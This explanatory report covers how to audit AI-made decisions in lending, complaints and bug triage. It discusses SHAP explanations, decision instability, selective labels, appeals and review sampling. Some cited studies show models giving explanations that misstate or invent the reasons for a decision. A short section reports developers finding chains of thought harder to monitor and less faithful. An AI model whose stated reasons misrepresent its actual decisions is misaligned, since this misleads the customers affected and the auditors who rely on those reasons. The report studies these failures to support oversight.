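Some financial institutions calculate the score with a conventional model and use a language model only to explain it. According to *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026), they are testing this for relationship managers, call-centre staff and compliance officers. These explanations are easier to check, because statisticians can calculate which inputs drove the score. A common method, SHAP, estimates how much each input raised or lowered a prediction by averaging its effect over different combinations of the other inputs.

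In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models write letters explaining why a conventional model had refused 100 applicants from a 1970s German dataset. For each applicant, the language models received the applicant's details and the three inputs with the largest effects, including the direction of each effect.

| Model | Applicant's details stated correctly | Direction of effect stated correctly |
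|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 92.7% |
| Mistral Large | 90.0% | 81.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 91.7% | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 96.1% | 60.5% |

GPT-4o mini's letters would pass a check of the applicant's details, but they got the direction of an effect wrong about 40% of the time. Most of the direction errors across the study were what the researchers call "plausible falsehoods", in which a model presents something that helped the applicant as a reason for the refusal. For instance, having no checking account counted in the applicant's favour in this dataset, but GPT-4o mini never described this correctly. An applicant who opened an account in response to such a letter might have reduced her chances of getting a loan.

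Sometimes the models had no obvious reason to report. In another of the study's datasets, on students at risk of failing, all three main inputs favoured the student in a third of the cases. For these cases, two Mistral models invented problems, such as past "challenges" for students who had never failed a class.

The models in that study could copy the right answer from a list in their prompt, but a language model that makes the prediction itself cannot. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) used SHAP to measure how each input affected the predictions of four small models from 2023 and 2024. The models predicted bankruptcies, loan repayments and lapsed licences. The researchers also asked each model whether each input would have a positive, negative or neutral effect. On average, the answers agreed with the measured effects for 25% to 57% of the inputs,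 depending on the model and prompt, compared with 33% for guessing. However, the question was about an input's effect on the task, not on the model's own answer, so a model could give a reasonable account of lending and still score badly.

There is less evidence about fraud. Gabani includes the integrity of explanations in a minimum checklist for using language models in fraud work, but most of the fraud studies he surveyed report other measures, such as accuracy.

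### What developers report about current models

The experiments above mostly used models that companies have since replaced, and the reasoning of newer models may not be more faithful. OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI's report also suggests that the reasoning is less faithful in some scenarios. Google DeepMind says that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors, although its reasoning remains legible. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its internal tests, but less of it in more powerful models.

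These are the companies' own results, and each company measures faithfulness differently. Davies and Bearman found that none of the three companies reports a full set of tests. They want developers to give qualified outsiders access to the raw chains of thought, which developers may withhold because competitors could train models on them.

### How explanations affect readers

An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which people answered questions with help from a language model that was sometimes wrong. They relied on its answers more when it explained them, whether the answers were right or wrong. When it explained a wrong answer, participants got only 17.2% of the questions right, fewer than when it gave a wrong answer without an explanation.

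Twenty-eight participants wrote that they had submitted a different answer from the model's when it gave no explanation. One said the lack of an explanation made the answer "too hard to trust". A company that requires a rationale for every decision therefore removes one possible reason for a reviewer to be suspicious.

Explanations had a better effect in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Participants who saw a language model's explanations recovered from 47.5% of its wrong answers, compared with 27.5% for those who saw only its answers. They also agreed with more of its correct answers and had higher overall accuracy (72.5% versus 48.5%).

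The type of task may explain the difference. An LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check the argument. A loan reviewer can similarly check a rationale if it cites particular transactions and policy clauses and the reviewer has access to them. Even on the LSAT, though, people missed more than half of the model's errors.

### How rationales can still help

The strongest evidence in favour of rationales comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026). They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what a model will do in a similar case. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases about matters such as health, income and employment. In most pairs, the cases differed in one or two details. Five other models were given the first case and the tested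 model's decision, then predicted its decision on the second case, once with its explanation and once without.

The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, for example, it gains 6 of the 20 points available, so the score is 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 36.5%. A model's own explanations were more useful than explanations other models wrote for the same answers, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about its decision that an outsider could not work out from the case.

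But 5% to 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, which again killed the men. Anyone relying on the stated principle would have predicted that it would drive on.

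A chain of thought is more likely to be informative when the model could not reach its answer without it. *Think Fast* (Gould, Ward and colleagues, 2026) estimates that, without writing out any reasoning, GPT-5.5 completes half of the tasks that take a person a little over three minutes. This task length has doubled roughly every year for the leading models. Adding up two years of irregular income probably takes a person longer than that, so the model may well use the written steps to get the total. Deciding whether that income is "stable" may take only a moment once the total is known, so the text is a better guide to the calculation than to the judgement.

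Written reasons also reveal errors that readers could not see from the decision alone. If the agent had refused the translator without giving a reason, nobody would have known that it believed she earned less than €500 in some months. A careful reader can catch contradictions too, as in the bug reports that models recognised as real failures and then dismissed.

### The rationale in an audit file

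*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) treats a model's explanations as claims that someone still has to check. An auditor can treat a rationale the same way, comparing its facts with the documents and its use of the policy with the policy itself. If either is wrong, the auditor has found an error, whatever produced the decision. If both are right, the rationale is evidence that an acceptable argument for the decision existed, but only weak evidence that the agent made the decision because of it.

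For the translator's file, an auditor could therefore write, "Debt payments exceed the limit on the twelve-month average, which the policy permits." To write, "The lender refused the loan because debt payments exceeded the limit", the auditor would also need the agent's decisions on altered copies of the file. Where the law requires a lender to give the principal reasons for a refusal, the second statement has to be true.

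## The same case can get different decisions

A decision is unstable if it changes when nothing relevant to the case has changed, such as after a rerun or a rewording. For example, an auditor who resubmits the freelance translator's file unchanged may find that the agent now approves the loan. The auditor then has two decisions on the same facts, each with a plausible rationale, and cannot tell from the rerun alone which one was wrong.

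### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it scores every candidate token and turns the scores into probabilities, and the software then picks a token at random using those probabilities, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. A token's probability is proportional to exp(score ÷ temperature), so lowering the temperature shifts probability towards the tokens with the highest scores. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token.

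Suppose the agent has to average the translator's income. At a temperature of 1, it has a 60% chance of using the last twelve months, which leads to a refusal, and a 40% chance of using two years, which leads to an approval. At a temperature of 0.5, her chance of approval falls to 31%. At zero, the agent refuses her every time. Its decisions are then repeatable, but they still depend on a small difference in probability between two averages that the policy permits.

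A company can also keep some randomness and fix the seed, a number that determines the sequence of random picks. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a seed controls only the sampling, so numerical variation remains. Some companies cannot lower the temperature at all, because reasoning models do not let users set it, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026).

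### Rounding at temperature zero

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result. With three significant digits, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,000, because the computer rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 after each addition. Adding the two fours first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why this affects users. A server processes several customers' requests in a batch, and the batch's size can change the order in which the server adds numbers. The decision on the translator's file can therefore depend on how busy the server was. A lender that rents the model from a provider cannot see or choose the batch.

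Most of these differences are tiny, but they can reverse the ranking of two tokens with similar probabilities. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. In one example, the probabilities were 49.75% for "know" and 43.91% for "have" in one run, but 46.64% for "know" and 46.65% for "have" in another. Everything the model writes after such a switch can differ. For one small reasoning model, accuracy on a set of competition maths problems varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Calculating with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers almost eliminated the variation. The variation probably affects judgement calls more than clear cases, because the competing answers are more likely to have similar probabilities.

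A company that runs its own servers can use software that gives the same result regardless of the batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for one such option. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), such fixes still depend on the type of chip, so a replay on newer hardware may give a different result.

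Larger models may be less consistent than smaller ones. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) tested five models on financial tasks at temperature zero. Two small models always repeated their output, while the largest, GPT-OSS-120B, was consistent only 12.5% of the time. That figure is very rough, with a confidence interval of 3.5% to 36%, but Rabanser and colleagues also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

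### Options, wording, documents and versions

The order of the options can affect the decision, so a model given "approve, refuse, refer" may decide differently when given "refer, refuse, approve". The wording of the prompt and the format of a table in a loan prompt can also affect it. When Rabanser and colleagues reworded each task five ways, the phrasing affected some models' success much more than others'. Most of the models handled technical faults, such as a failed tool call, well.

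An agent that writes its own search queries can also retrieve different evidence each time. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) describes a synthetic case in which Claude Sonnet 5 looked up earlier fixes for a data error in three separate runs. In one run, its query returned nothing. In the other two, a slightly different phrasing returned a record of 50 earlier cases that had ended in escalation. The agent escalated in all three runs, including the one in which it found no precedent.

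Replacing the model can change the result more than rewording the prompt does. In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026), switching models changed the ratings more than adding a psychiatrist persona or reversing the letters that stood for the answers.

| Source of instability | Can a log capture it? | Can the company switch it off? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Yes, by recording the temperature, the seed and the output | Often, with temperature zero or a fixed seed, if the provider allows it |
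| Rounding | Only partly on a rented model, because the batch is hidden | On its own servers, at some cost in speed |
| Option order | Yes, in the prompt | It can fix one order, though another might give a different decision |
| Wording | Yes, if the log keeps the full text | For its own instructions, but not for what customers write |
| Retrieved documents | Yes, if the log keeps every query and result | In a test with stored results, but not in live work |
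| Model version | Yes, if the provider identifies the exact version | Only until the provider withdraws that version |

### One complaint in 36 styles

In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) measured how much the wording of a complaint affects its outcome. He had two language models rewrite US consumers' complaints about financial companies, each in 36 styles, with instructions to preserve every fact. The styles combined two ages, three types of place, two levels of education and three levels of socioeconomic status. Three systems then decided whether each version deserved no action, a non-monetary remedy or money.

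Two of the systems, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, are older, small models. The third, Jev, returns a probability for each option instead of text. Priest set the threshold so that Jev awarded money as often as the GPT model it was being compared with. The main test used 1,000 complaints that he had held back from the earlier analysis.

Complaints written in older, college-educated or higher-status styles received slightly more generous remedies. Across all systems, the largest gap in the share of complaints awarded money was 0.47 percentage points, between college and high-school styles with GPT-4o-mini.

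Individual decisions were less steady. The first three columns of figures below are Priest's, and the last follows from them by arithmetic.

| System | Versions awarded money | Two versions of a complaint get different monetary decisions | Complaints with mixed monetary decisions across the 36 styles | If one version gets money, chance that another does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6% | 3.8% | 14.6% | 22% |
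| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 6.3% | 22.9% | 28% |
| Jev | 8.6% or 11.4% | 2.6–3.3% | 10.0–12.6% | 11–19% |

The 3.8% looks small because most complaints get no money, whatever style they are written in. Among customers who did get money from GPT-4o-mini, more than one in five would have got none with a different version of the same complaint.

Social style explained little of this. For Jev, style effects that appeared in both models' rewrites accounted for an estimated 1.6% of the variation among versions of the same complaint. Another 47% came from which model had rewritten the complaint, 39% came mostly from the particular phrasing, and 12% came from option order and noise between runs. GPT-4o-mini also changed 2.8% of its remedies when it later decided identical texts again at temperature zero.

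Priest also checked that the systems responded to facts. For 200 complaints, he had a model add a documented bank error that cost the customer money, or recast the problem as the customer's own mistake. GPT-4o-mini awarded money 91.5 percentage points more often for the strengthened complaints than for the weakened ones. Across the three systems, the effect of changing the facts was 49 to 387 times as large as the largest gap between groups. That comparison doesn't show whether decisions on individual complaints are stable, because opposite changes to individual complaints cancel out when the gap between groups is calculated.

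Some of the differing decisions would have been justified if the rewrites had changed the facts, so two other models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2, compared a sample of rewrites with the originals. Claude found a change that could affect the remedy in 3.3% of them and GPT-5.2 in 11.7%, and they rarely flagged the same ones. Excluding every rewrite that either model flagged, or in which a dollar amount changed, lowered GPT-4o-mini's disagreement rate only from 5.0% to 4.7%. This check covered 40 complaints.

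As a remedy, Priest had every version rewritten in one plain, polite style before the decision. In a test on 500 complaints, the rewriting cut GPT-4o-mini's education gap by 94% and its status gap by 87%, although a smaller repeat test was too imprecise to confirm the reductions. With Jev, the rewriting reversed the age and education gaps, so that younger and less educated styles did better. It did not detectably make individual decisions more consistent with either system. With a majority vote over three standard styles, the rate at which GPT-4o-mini's monetary decisions differed fell from 4.1% to 3.6%, which could be due to chance.

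The study has no correct remedies to compare the decisions with, so it measures instability and not error. The styles are a model's imitation of how groups write, so real customers' writing may have larger or smaller effects.

### Why a fair average can hide arbitrary decisions

Suppose 1,000 customers each submit a complaint in a plain version and a formal version.

| Outcome | Complaints |
|---|---|
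| Money for both versions | 60 |
| Money only for the plain version | 40 |
| Money only for the formal version | 42 |
| Money for neither | 858 |

The plain versions succeed 100 times and the formal ones 102 times, a gap of 0.2 percentage points. Yet style alone decided whether 82 customers got money. Of these, 40 lost out by writing formally and 42 by writing plainly. These losses nearly cancel in the totals, so a fairness audit that compared only the totals would find almost no difference.

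### How consistent people are

People who decide such cases also disagree, often by more than their employers expect. In a noise audit, several professionals independently assess the same case. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* describes one at an insurance company. The median difference was 55% between underwriters' prices for identical policies and 43% between claims adjusters' payouts for identical claims. When researchers asked 828 executives how much variation they expected in expert judgements, the median answer was 10%. Harvard Business Review's *Noise* describes a customer who accidentally sent the same application to two offices of a financial firm, received very different quotes and went to a competitor.

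Experts agree more when they have explicit rules and a narrower question. For *InsClaimBench* (2026), a benchmark of insurance claims, two pairs of claims experts independently applied detailed written rules to complete files. Each pair agreed on about 91% of the yes-or-no judgements. These percentages cannot be compared with the noise audit's results, because two people can easily agree on yes or no but seldom on an exact price. Priest did not test human complaint handlers, so it is unknown whether they would be more consistent than his three systems.

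NTU's *Why AI Still Makes Unpredictable Decisions* summarises a 2025 experiment that gave the same scenarios to people and to leading language models. When a scenario was repeated, the models were far more consistent than people, but they often reacted more sharply to small changes in it. The scenarios concerned risk, probability and trade-offs, not loan files or refund claims. An employer that only repeats identical cases could therefore conclude that a model is more consistent than its staff, and miss the model's sensitivity to small changes.

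Agents also have more opportunities to vary than a model that answers one question. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task in a set that included refunds and booking changes. They scored consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. Consistency was low across the models, and newer models were not reliably more consistent. In *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments* (2026), the performance of 13 models fell by up to 20% when they had to succeed repeatedly.

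People and models can also be inconsistent by making decisions that don't match their own assessments. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (2026) compared experts' and models' decisions on disability benefits. Neither group's ratings of a person's functioning were significantly related to how often the group granted the benefit.

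### When one system decides every case

Suppose one of a lender's 50 loan officers always uses the shorter average for freelancers. A freelancer has a 2% chance of getting that officer, and someone else may read her next application. If the lender replaces all 50 officers with an agent that also does this, every freelancer gets the shorter average each time she applies. Applying to another lender may not help if that lender uses the same model.

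Priest cites Creel and Hellman's argument that arbitrariness matters morally in its own right, especially when one system makes a large number of decisions. He also warns that knowing which facts and phrasings influence a system could help customers present their cases, or help a firm adjust the system in its own favour while still passing group tests.

However, a single system is easier to test than human staff, because it can decide 36 versions of the same complaint without any memory of the others. A human complaint handler would recognise the complaint. A lender that finds a recurring error in the agent's decisions can also correct it for every applicant at once.

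### What a replay needs

A replay runs a recorded case again and compares the result with the original. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, sets out a protocol for it. Applied to a loan, a bug report or an abuse case, the record should hold:

- the complete case file as the agent received it, including the customer's own wording;
- the exact model version, the instructions, the order of the options, the tool definitions and the rule for when to stop;
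- the temperature, seed and other settings that the software actually sent;
- every tool call in order, with its inputs, full results, errors and retries;
- the text of the policy in force that day;
- the model's raw answer, the decision that the software extracted from it and the action that followed.

Khatchadourian's early logs listed Claude's temperature as zero, although the software had never sent that setting. When the software could not find a valid decision in a model's answer, it entered a default, and the logs did not distinguish these defaults from the model's actual decisions. If a lender used software that worked the same way and defaulted to "refuse", its records could include refusals that no model had made.

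When rerunning a case, the auditor must also choose between live and stored data. If the agent searches live databases again, a changed decision may reflect new information. Stored results let the auditor hold the evidence constant, but the auditor then needs a rule for handling queries the agent did not run the first time.

### What a successful replay does not prove

If an agent would refuse the translator 90% of the time and approve her 10% of the time, one rerun will match the original decision 82% of the time. Three runs will all agree 73% of the time, and eight runs will all agree 43% of the time. A few matching reruns therefore cannot rule out substantial instability. Reruns also use the same wording, so they cannot show what would have happened if she had described her income differently.

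An agent can also reach the same decision through different steps. In the *DFAH-Bench* experiments, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 each decided up to 100 synthetic financial cases three times. Decisions matched 94% to 95% of the time, but the full sequence of tool calls, including inputs and results, matched only 45% to 52% of the time. Some of these differences were harmless, such as a differently phrased note to a human colleague.

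The record may be incomplete. Khatchadourian deleted the same tool calls from the records of repeated runs, and the records still matched one another perfectly. Comparing them with a separate log, made as each tool finished, revealed every deletion.

An agent can repeat a wrong decision as reliably as a right one. Khatchadourian tested two systems that decide whether a banking agent may carry out an action: Jev and a system based on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each judged 108 constructed situations three times, and the correct answers were derived from explicit rules. Jev repeated its most common verdict 98.7% of the time, compared with 93.1% for the DeepSeek system. But only 54.5% of Jev's verdicts matched the correct answers, compared with 82.6% of the DeepSeek system's. Jev gave the same wrong verdict all three times in 46 situations, while the DeepSeek system did so in 9.

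A replay also doesn't show that the stated reason produced the decision. The call-centre note in the translator's file may have swayed the agent, and every exact copy of the file contains that note, so the agent may refuse her and give the same reason every time.

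## Why wrong adverse decisions leave little evidence

If the lender wrongly refuses the freelance translator, no later event will expose the mistake, because she never gets a loan to repay. If the lender wrongly approved her, her missed payments would reveal the error.

This is the selective labels problem, in which the decision determines whether anyone observes the true outcome. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues coined the term in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge releases him.

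### Outcomes that nobody observes

Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 30 of the 600 default. If approved, the 400 refused applicants might have defaulted at a slightly higher rate or a much higher one.

| | Refused applicants would have defaulted at 10% | Refused applicants would have defaulted at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Approved applicants who defaulted | 30 of 600 | 30 of 600 |
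| Refused applicants who would have defaulted | 40 of 400 | 160 of 400 |
| Refused applicants who would have repaid | 360 of 400 | 240 of 400 |

The lender can see only the first row, so its records are the same in both cases. If every refused applicant had a 10% risk of default and the lender's policy accepts that risk, all 400 refusals were wrong. If the risk was 40%, most or all of the refusals may have been right.

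D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting this problem as a graduate student advising a company that wanted to use machine learning for small loans. When the model would have refused a loan that an officer had approved, the repayment records showed which of them was right, but there were no such records for loans that an officer had refused and the model would have approved.

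When a software team dismisses a bug report, it stops investigating, so the report stays recorded as a "non-bug" whether or not the defect exists. Similarly, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) explains that a child-protection hotline can observe outcomes only for the calls its staff decide to follow up. Dismissed bug reports are easier to check later than refused loans. A team can still run last year's version of a spreadsheet program and export a file with empty rows to see whether the reported bug occurs, but a lender cannot go back and make the loan to see whether the applicant would have repaid it.

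Once the shop has closed a customer's account, she cannot show later good conduct there. Other evidence disappears too, such as when she throws away the broken vase or the courier deletes its delivery scans. In this setting, wrong favourable decisions can be just as hard to detect, because a shop that believes a false claim pays the refund and closes the case.

Selective labels also distort what a company learns from experience. A lender that tightens its criteria will usually see fewer defaults, but its records won't show how many good applicants it turned away. D'Amour points out that the errors a lender can observe mostly harm the lender, while those it can't observe mostly harm the applicant. A company that adjusts its agent only when it notices an error may therefore unintentionally make the agent harsher over time.

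### Estimating what refused applicants would have done

Lenders have tried for decades to estimate the missing outcomes, a practice known as reject inference. The simplest method is to train a model on approved applicants and apply it to the refused ones. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of credit scoring for small Malaysian businesses, used this method on 264 refused applicants. The model classed 256 as high risk and none as low risk, and the study concludes that the refusals were "not arbitrary".

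That check is partly circular. The model's training data covered only applicants who had met the lender's criteria, so it contained little evidence of whether any of those criteria were mistaken. The model's scores show that the refused applicants resembled the riskier approved ones, but not that they would have defaulted.

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, checked whether refused mortgage applicants were behind on any other type of credit 24 months after applying, which they could do for nearly all of them. However, someone who pays her credit card on time might still struggle with a mortgage, and being refused could affect how she manages her other debts.

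Testing how well reject inference works requires a lender that has approved some loans at random. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from one such lender, Monedo, which made small loans in Spain. Monedo approved 1,967 applications at random, including some it would normally have refused. Of the randomly approved borrowers, 66% fell behind for at least three months in a row, compared with 39% of those approved in the usual way. Monedo normally approved 20% to 40% of applicants. If the two groups are comparable, about 73% to 84% of the people it normally refused would have fallen that far behind, so most refusals were justified, but the other 16% to 27% were people who would not have.

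The random sample also let Kozodoi and colleagues compare methods of reject inference. Given one good and one bad borrower, a model built without refused applicants rated the bad one as riskier 80% of the time. Their own method, which estimates outcomes for some refused applicants, raised this to 82%. Assuming that every refused applicant would have defaulted lowered it to 67%. They conclude that reject inference has only "modest potential" to improve credit models.

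They were more successful at predicting a model's performance on the whole population of applicants. Testing a model only on approved applicants can make it look much better than it is. In one of their simulations, the estimated share of bad loans among those the model approved was about 1.4% in such a test, but the share was about 21% among new applicants. On the Monedo data, evaluation was much more accurate when it included refused applicants, using prior estimates of their risk.

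### When the records are enough

The missing outcomes can be estimated from past decisions if the record contains everything that influenced each decision and every kind of applicant had some chance of approval. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives methods for exact estimates under these conditions, but only partial answers if the decision-maker also used unrecorded information. In that case, according to *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020), reject inference (estimating how rejected applicants would have repaid) relies entirely on expert judgement, and nobody can test whether it is appropriate.

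An agent can meet the first condition more easily than a loan officer can, because a complete log contains everything the agent read, while the officer may have been influenced by an applicant's manner on the phone. The second condition is harder for a very consistent agent to meet. If it refuses every applicant whose file contains a critical call-centre note, no approved applicant will have such a note, and the lender cannot learn whether the note matters. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes the same problem in human decisions.

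Some inconsistency in the agent's decisions would make wrong refusals easier to detect. If the agent approves files like the translator's 40% of the time, the approved applicants show roughly how the refused ones would have behaved. This would be an accidental experiment, but the lender would be treating similar people differently.

Differences between human decision-makers can serve the same purpose. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues proposed a method for this called contraction. Suppose a lenient loan officer approves 80% of applicants and a strict one approves 60%, and both see similar applicants. An analyst takes the lenient officer's loans, whose outcomes are known, and removes those with the highest model-predicted risk until the remaining loans cover only 60% of that officer's applicants. The analyst then compares the default rate among the remaining loans with the strict officer's.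 A lender that has replaced all its officers with one agent no longer has a lenient officer to compare the agent with.

The lender could also compare two live systems by assigning applicants to them at random. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael et al., 2024) develops this approach for people who decide with and without AI advice. Suppose each group of officers receives 1,000 applicants. Officers without advice approve 600, of whom 30 default and 570 repay. Officers with advice approve 620, of whom 28 default and 592 repay. Random assignment gives both groups about the same number of applicants who would repay, so the advised officers refused about 22 fewer of them, apart from chance. The lender still does not know how many applicants who would have repaid were refused by either group in total.

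An agent that has only judged old files is harder to assess. Suppose an agent reviews the original 1,000 applications. It would approve 580 of the 600 applicants the lender approved, including 25 who defaulted, and 50 of the 400 the lender refused. Its default rate would be 4% if all 50 would have repaid and 12% if none would have. The lender's rate was 5%, so the test cannot show whether the agent would do better.

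### Why appeals are a biased sample of errors

Appeals can reveal some of the missing errors, but only if the people affected appeal. The applicant whose sister's deposit the agent left out may not appeal, because her refusal letter does not mention the deposit. The translator may apply to another lender, and the user who reported the missing rows may find a workaround. A customer is unlikely to spend an hour contesting a €12 refund. Errors that do little harm to each person can therefore be common and still produce few appeals.

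People who appeal tend to have more at stake, better evidence or more practice dealing with companies. Someone who runs hundreds of fraudulent accounts may routinely appeal every ban, while a wrongly banned customer who does not write the company's language well may give up after one automated reply.

The reversal rate (the share of appeals that succeed) depends on all of this and on how well the company reviews appeals. In the following invented example, neither company reverses a correct ban.

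| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Customers banned | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrongly banned | 20 | 200 |
| Wrongly banned customers who appeal | 6 | 50 |
| Rightly banned customers who appeal | 94 | 50 |
| Bans reversed | 5 | 5 |
| Reversal rate | 5% | 5% |

Company B makes ten times as many mistakes, but its reversal rate is the same. Its reviewers correct only 5 of the 50 wrongful bans they see, perhaps because they rely on the agent's rationale. Published appeal figures cannot distinguish these cases unless companies also measure how many errors are never appealed.

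A higher reversal rate isn't necessarily a bad sign, since reviewers may have become more careful. If a company makes appeals easier, the rate may fall because more people with weak cases appeal, even though the company corrects more errors. Kath and colleagues suggest that conversational agents could handle the first stage of an appeal by collecting the user's explanation and summarising it for a human reviewer. That might help people who now give up, but the company could not compare its new reversal rate directly with the old one.

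A company can still learn from appeals what kinds of mistakes an agent makes, and the number of correct reversals is a minimum for the number of errors. But to estimate the total, the company has to select cases for review whether or not anyone has complained.

### Sampling dismissed bug reports

Suppose a team receives 1,000 bug reports, of which 200 describe real bugs. Its agent correctly classifies 90% of the reports that describe real bugs and 80% of the rest.

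| | Agent accepts | Agent dismisses |
|---|---|---|
| 200 real bugs | 180 | 20 |
| 800 non-bugs | 160 | 640 |
| Total | 340 | 660 |

Developers will discover many of the 160 accepted non-bugs when they try to fix them. The 20 dismissed bugs are scattered among 660 closed reports. The team could accurately report either that 3% of its dismissals are wrong or that it dismisses 10% of real bugs. Anyone comparing two teams needs to know which figure each one reports.

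If a reviewer reads 33 dismissed reports chosen at random, she will find one real bug on average, but about a third of the time she will find none. A precise estimate takes many more. The usual formula for the sample size at 95% confidence is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

where p is the expected error rate and m is the margin of error. For a 3% rate and a margin of one percentage point, n is about 1,100 dismissed reports. At 20 minutes each, reading them would take about 370 hours. This figure assumes a large stream of reports. For a single batch of 660, about 415 would be enough, because the sample would include most of the batch.

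If the reviewer finds no errors in n randomly chosen cases, the true error rate is probably below 3/n. This is called the "rule of three", and it holds because a higher rate would produce a sample with no errors less than about 5% of the time. A hundred clean cases are compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes 3,000 clean cases. The rule assumes that the reviewer recognises every error. If she misses half of them, the limit doubles to about 6/n.

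If the team samples at random from all reports, it must draw about 6,000 to get 300 from a group that makes up 5% of the total, such as users of one operating system. If its records identify the group's members, it can select 300 reports directly from that group instead. Even with 300 reports, a 3% error rate would have a margin of error of about two percentage points. When the team combines groups for an overall estimate, it must weight each one by its true share of cases.

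The team can also concentrate on dismissals that look doubtful, as long as it samples the rest. Suppose it reviews all 60 dismissals in which the agent expressed low confidence and finds 12 real bugs. It also reviews 150 of the other 600 and finds 2, which suggests about 8 among the 600. The estimated total is then 20, from 210 reviews. The estimate of 8 is rough, and the true number among the 600 could be as high as 28. If the team had reviewed only the low-confidence dismissals, it would have concluded that 12 dismissals were wrong.

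### Approving some refused loans at random

The best way to find out whether refused applicants would repay is to lend to some of them. If the lender in the first example randomly approves 40 of its 400 refused applicants, it can expect about 4 defaults if their default risk is 10% and about 16 if it is 40%. At an average loss of €3,000 per default, the test would cost about €12,000 or €48,000, less the interest from those who repay. Borrowers who default would also be left with debt and damaged credit records.

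Karlan and Zinman's *Expanding Credit Access* (2008) describes an experiment like this with a South African lender that charged 200% a year on small loans. Its managers suspected that branch staff were too strict. Loan officers refused 1,492 new applicants, and the experiment excluded 705 whom the officers judged too uncreditworthy to include. A computer program randomly selected 325 of the remaining 787 for the officers to approve. The officers, whose pay gave them reason to be cautious, lent to only 53% of those selected.

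Of these 172 borrowers, 71.5% repaid in full, compared with 76.4% of those the officers had approved in the usual way. With so few loans, the difference could be due to chance. The extra loans appear to have been profitable, though much less so than ordinary ones. The officers chose which of the 325 would get a loan, so the rest might have repaid less reliably. The experiment also provides no evidence about the 705 it excluded.

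Karlan and Zinman also measured how refusal affected the applicants. Six to twelve months later, the 325 selected applicants were 11 percentage points more likely to have a job than the 462 others, and their households were 5.8 points less likely to report hunger. These differences appeared even though only about half of the 325 had received the loan. The selected applicants' mental health seemed somewhat worse, mainly because of stress. A lender would not see any of these effects in its own accounts.

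Most of the people Monedo refused would probably have fallen behind on payments, while many of the borderline applicants the South African lender refused were nearly as reliable as those it approved. Neither lender used a language model, but if an agent refused applicants, it would be just as hard to see whether they would have repaid.

A lender can reduce the cost of random approvals by giving borderline applicants a higher chance of approval than risky ones. It must record each applicant's chance so that it can weight the results. It still can't observe how any group with no chance of approval would have repaid.

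Random approval is less informative about abuse. A shop could pay some of the refund claims it would normally refuse, but paying them would not show whether the parcels had gone missing. It could instead leave some suspected accounts open under closer monitoring. Their later conduct would be imperfect evidence, because an abuser may behave well for a while. When the suspected abuse involves threats or child exploitation, the possible harm to other people rules out such an experiment.

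### Second decisions and reopened reports

In a blind second decision, an experienced person decides the case again without seeing the agent's decision or rationale. The company should include some cases that the agent decided favourably, so that the reviewer cannot assume every case was a refusal. This works in all three settings and mainly requires staff time.

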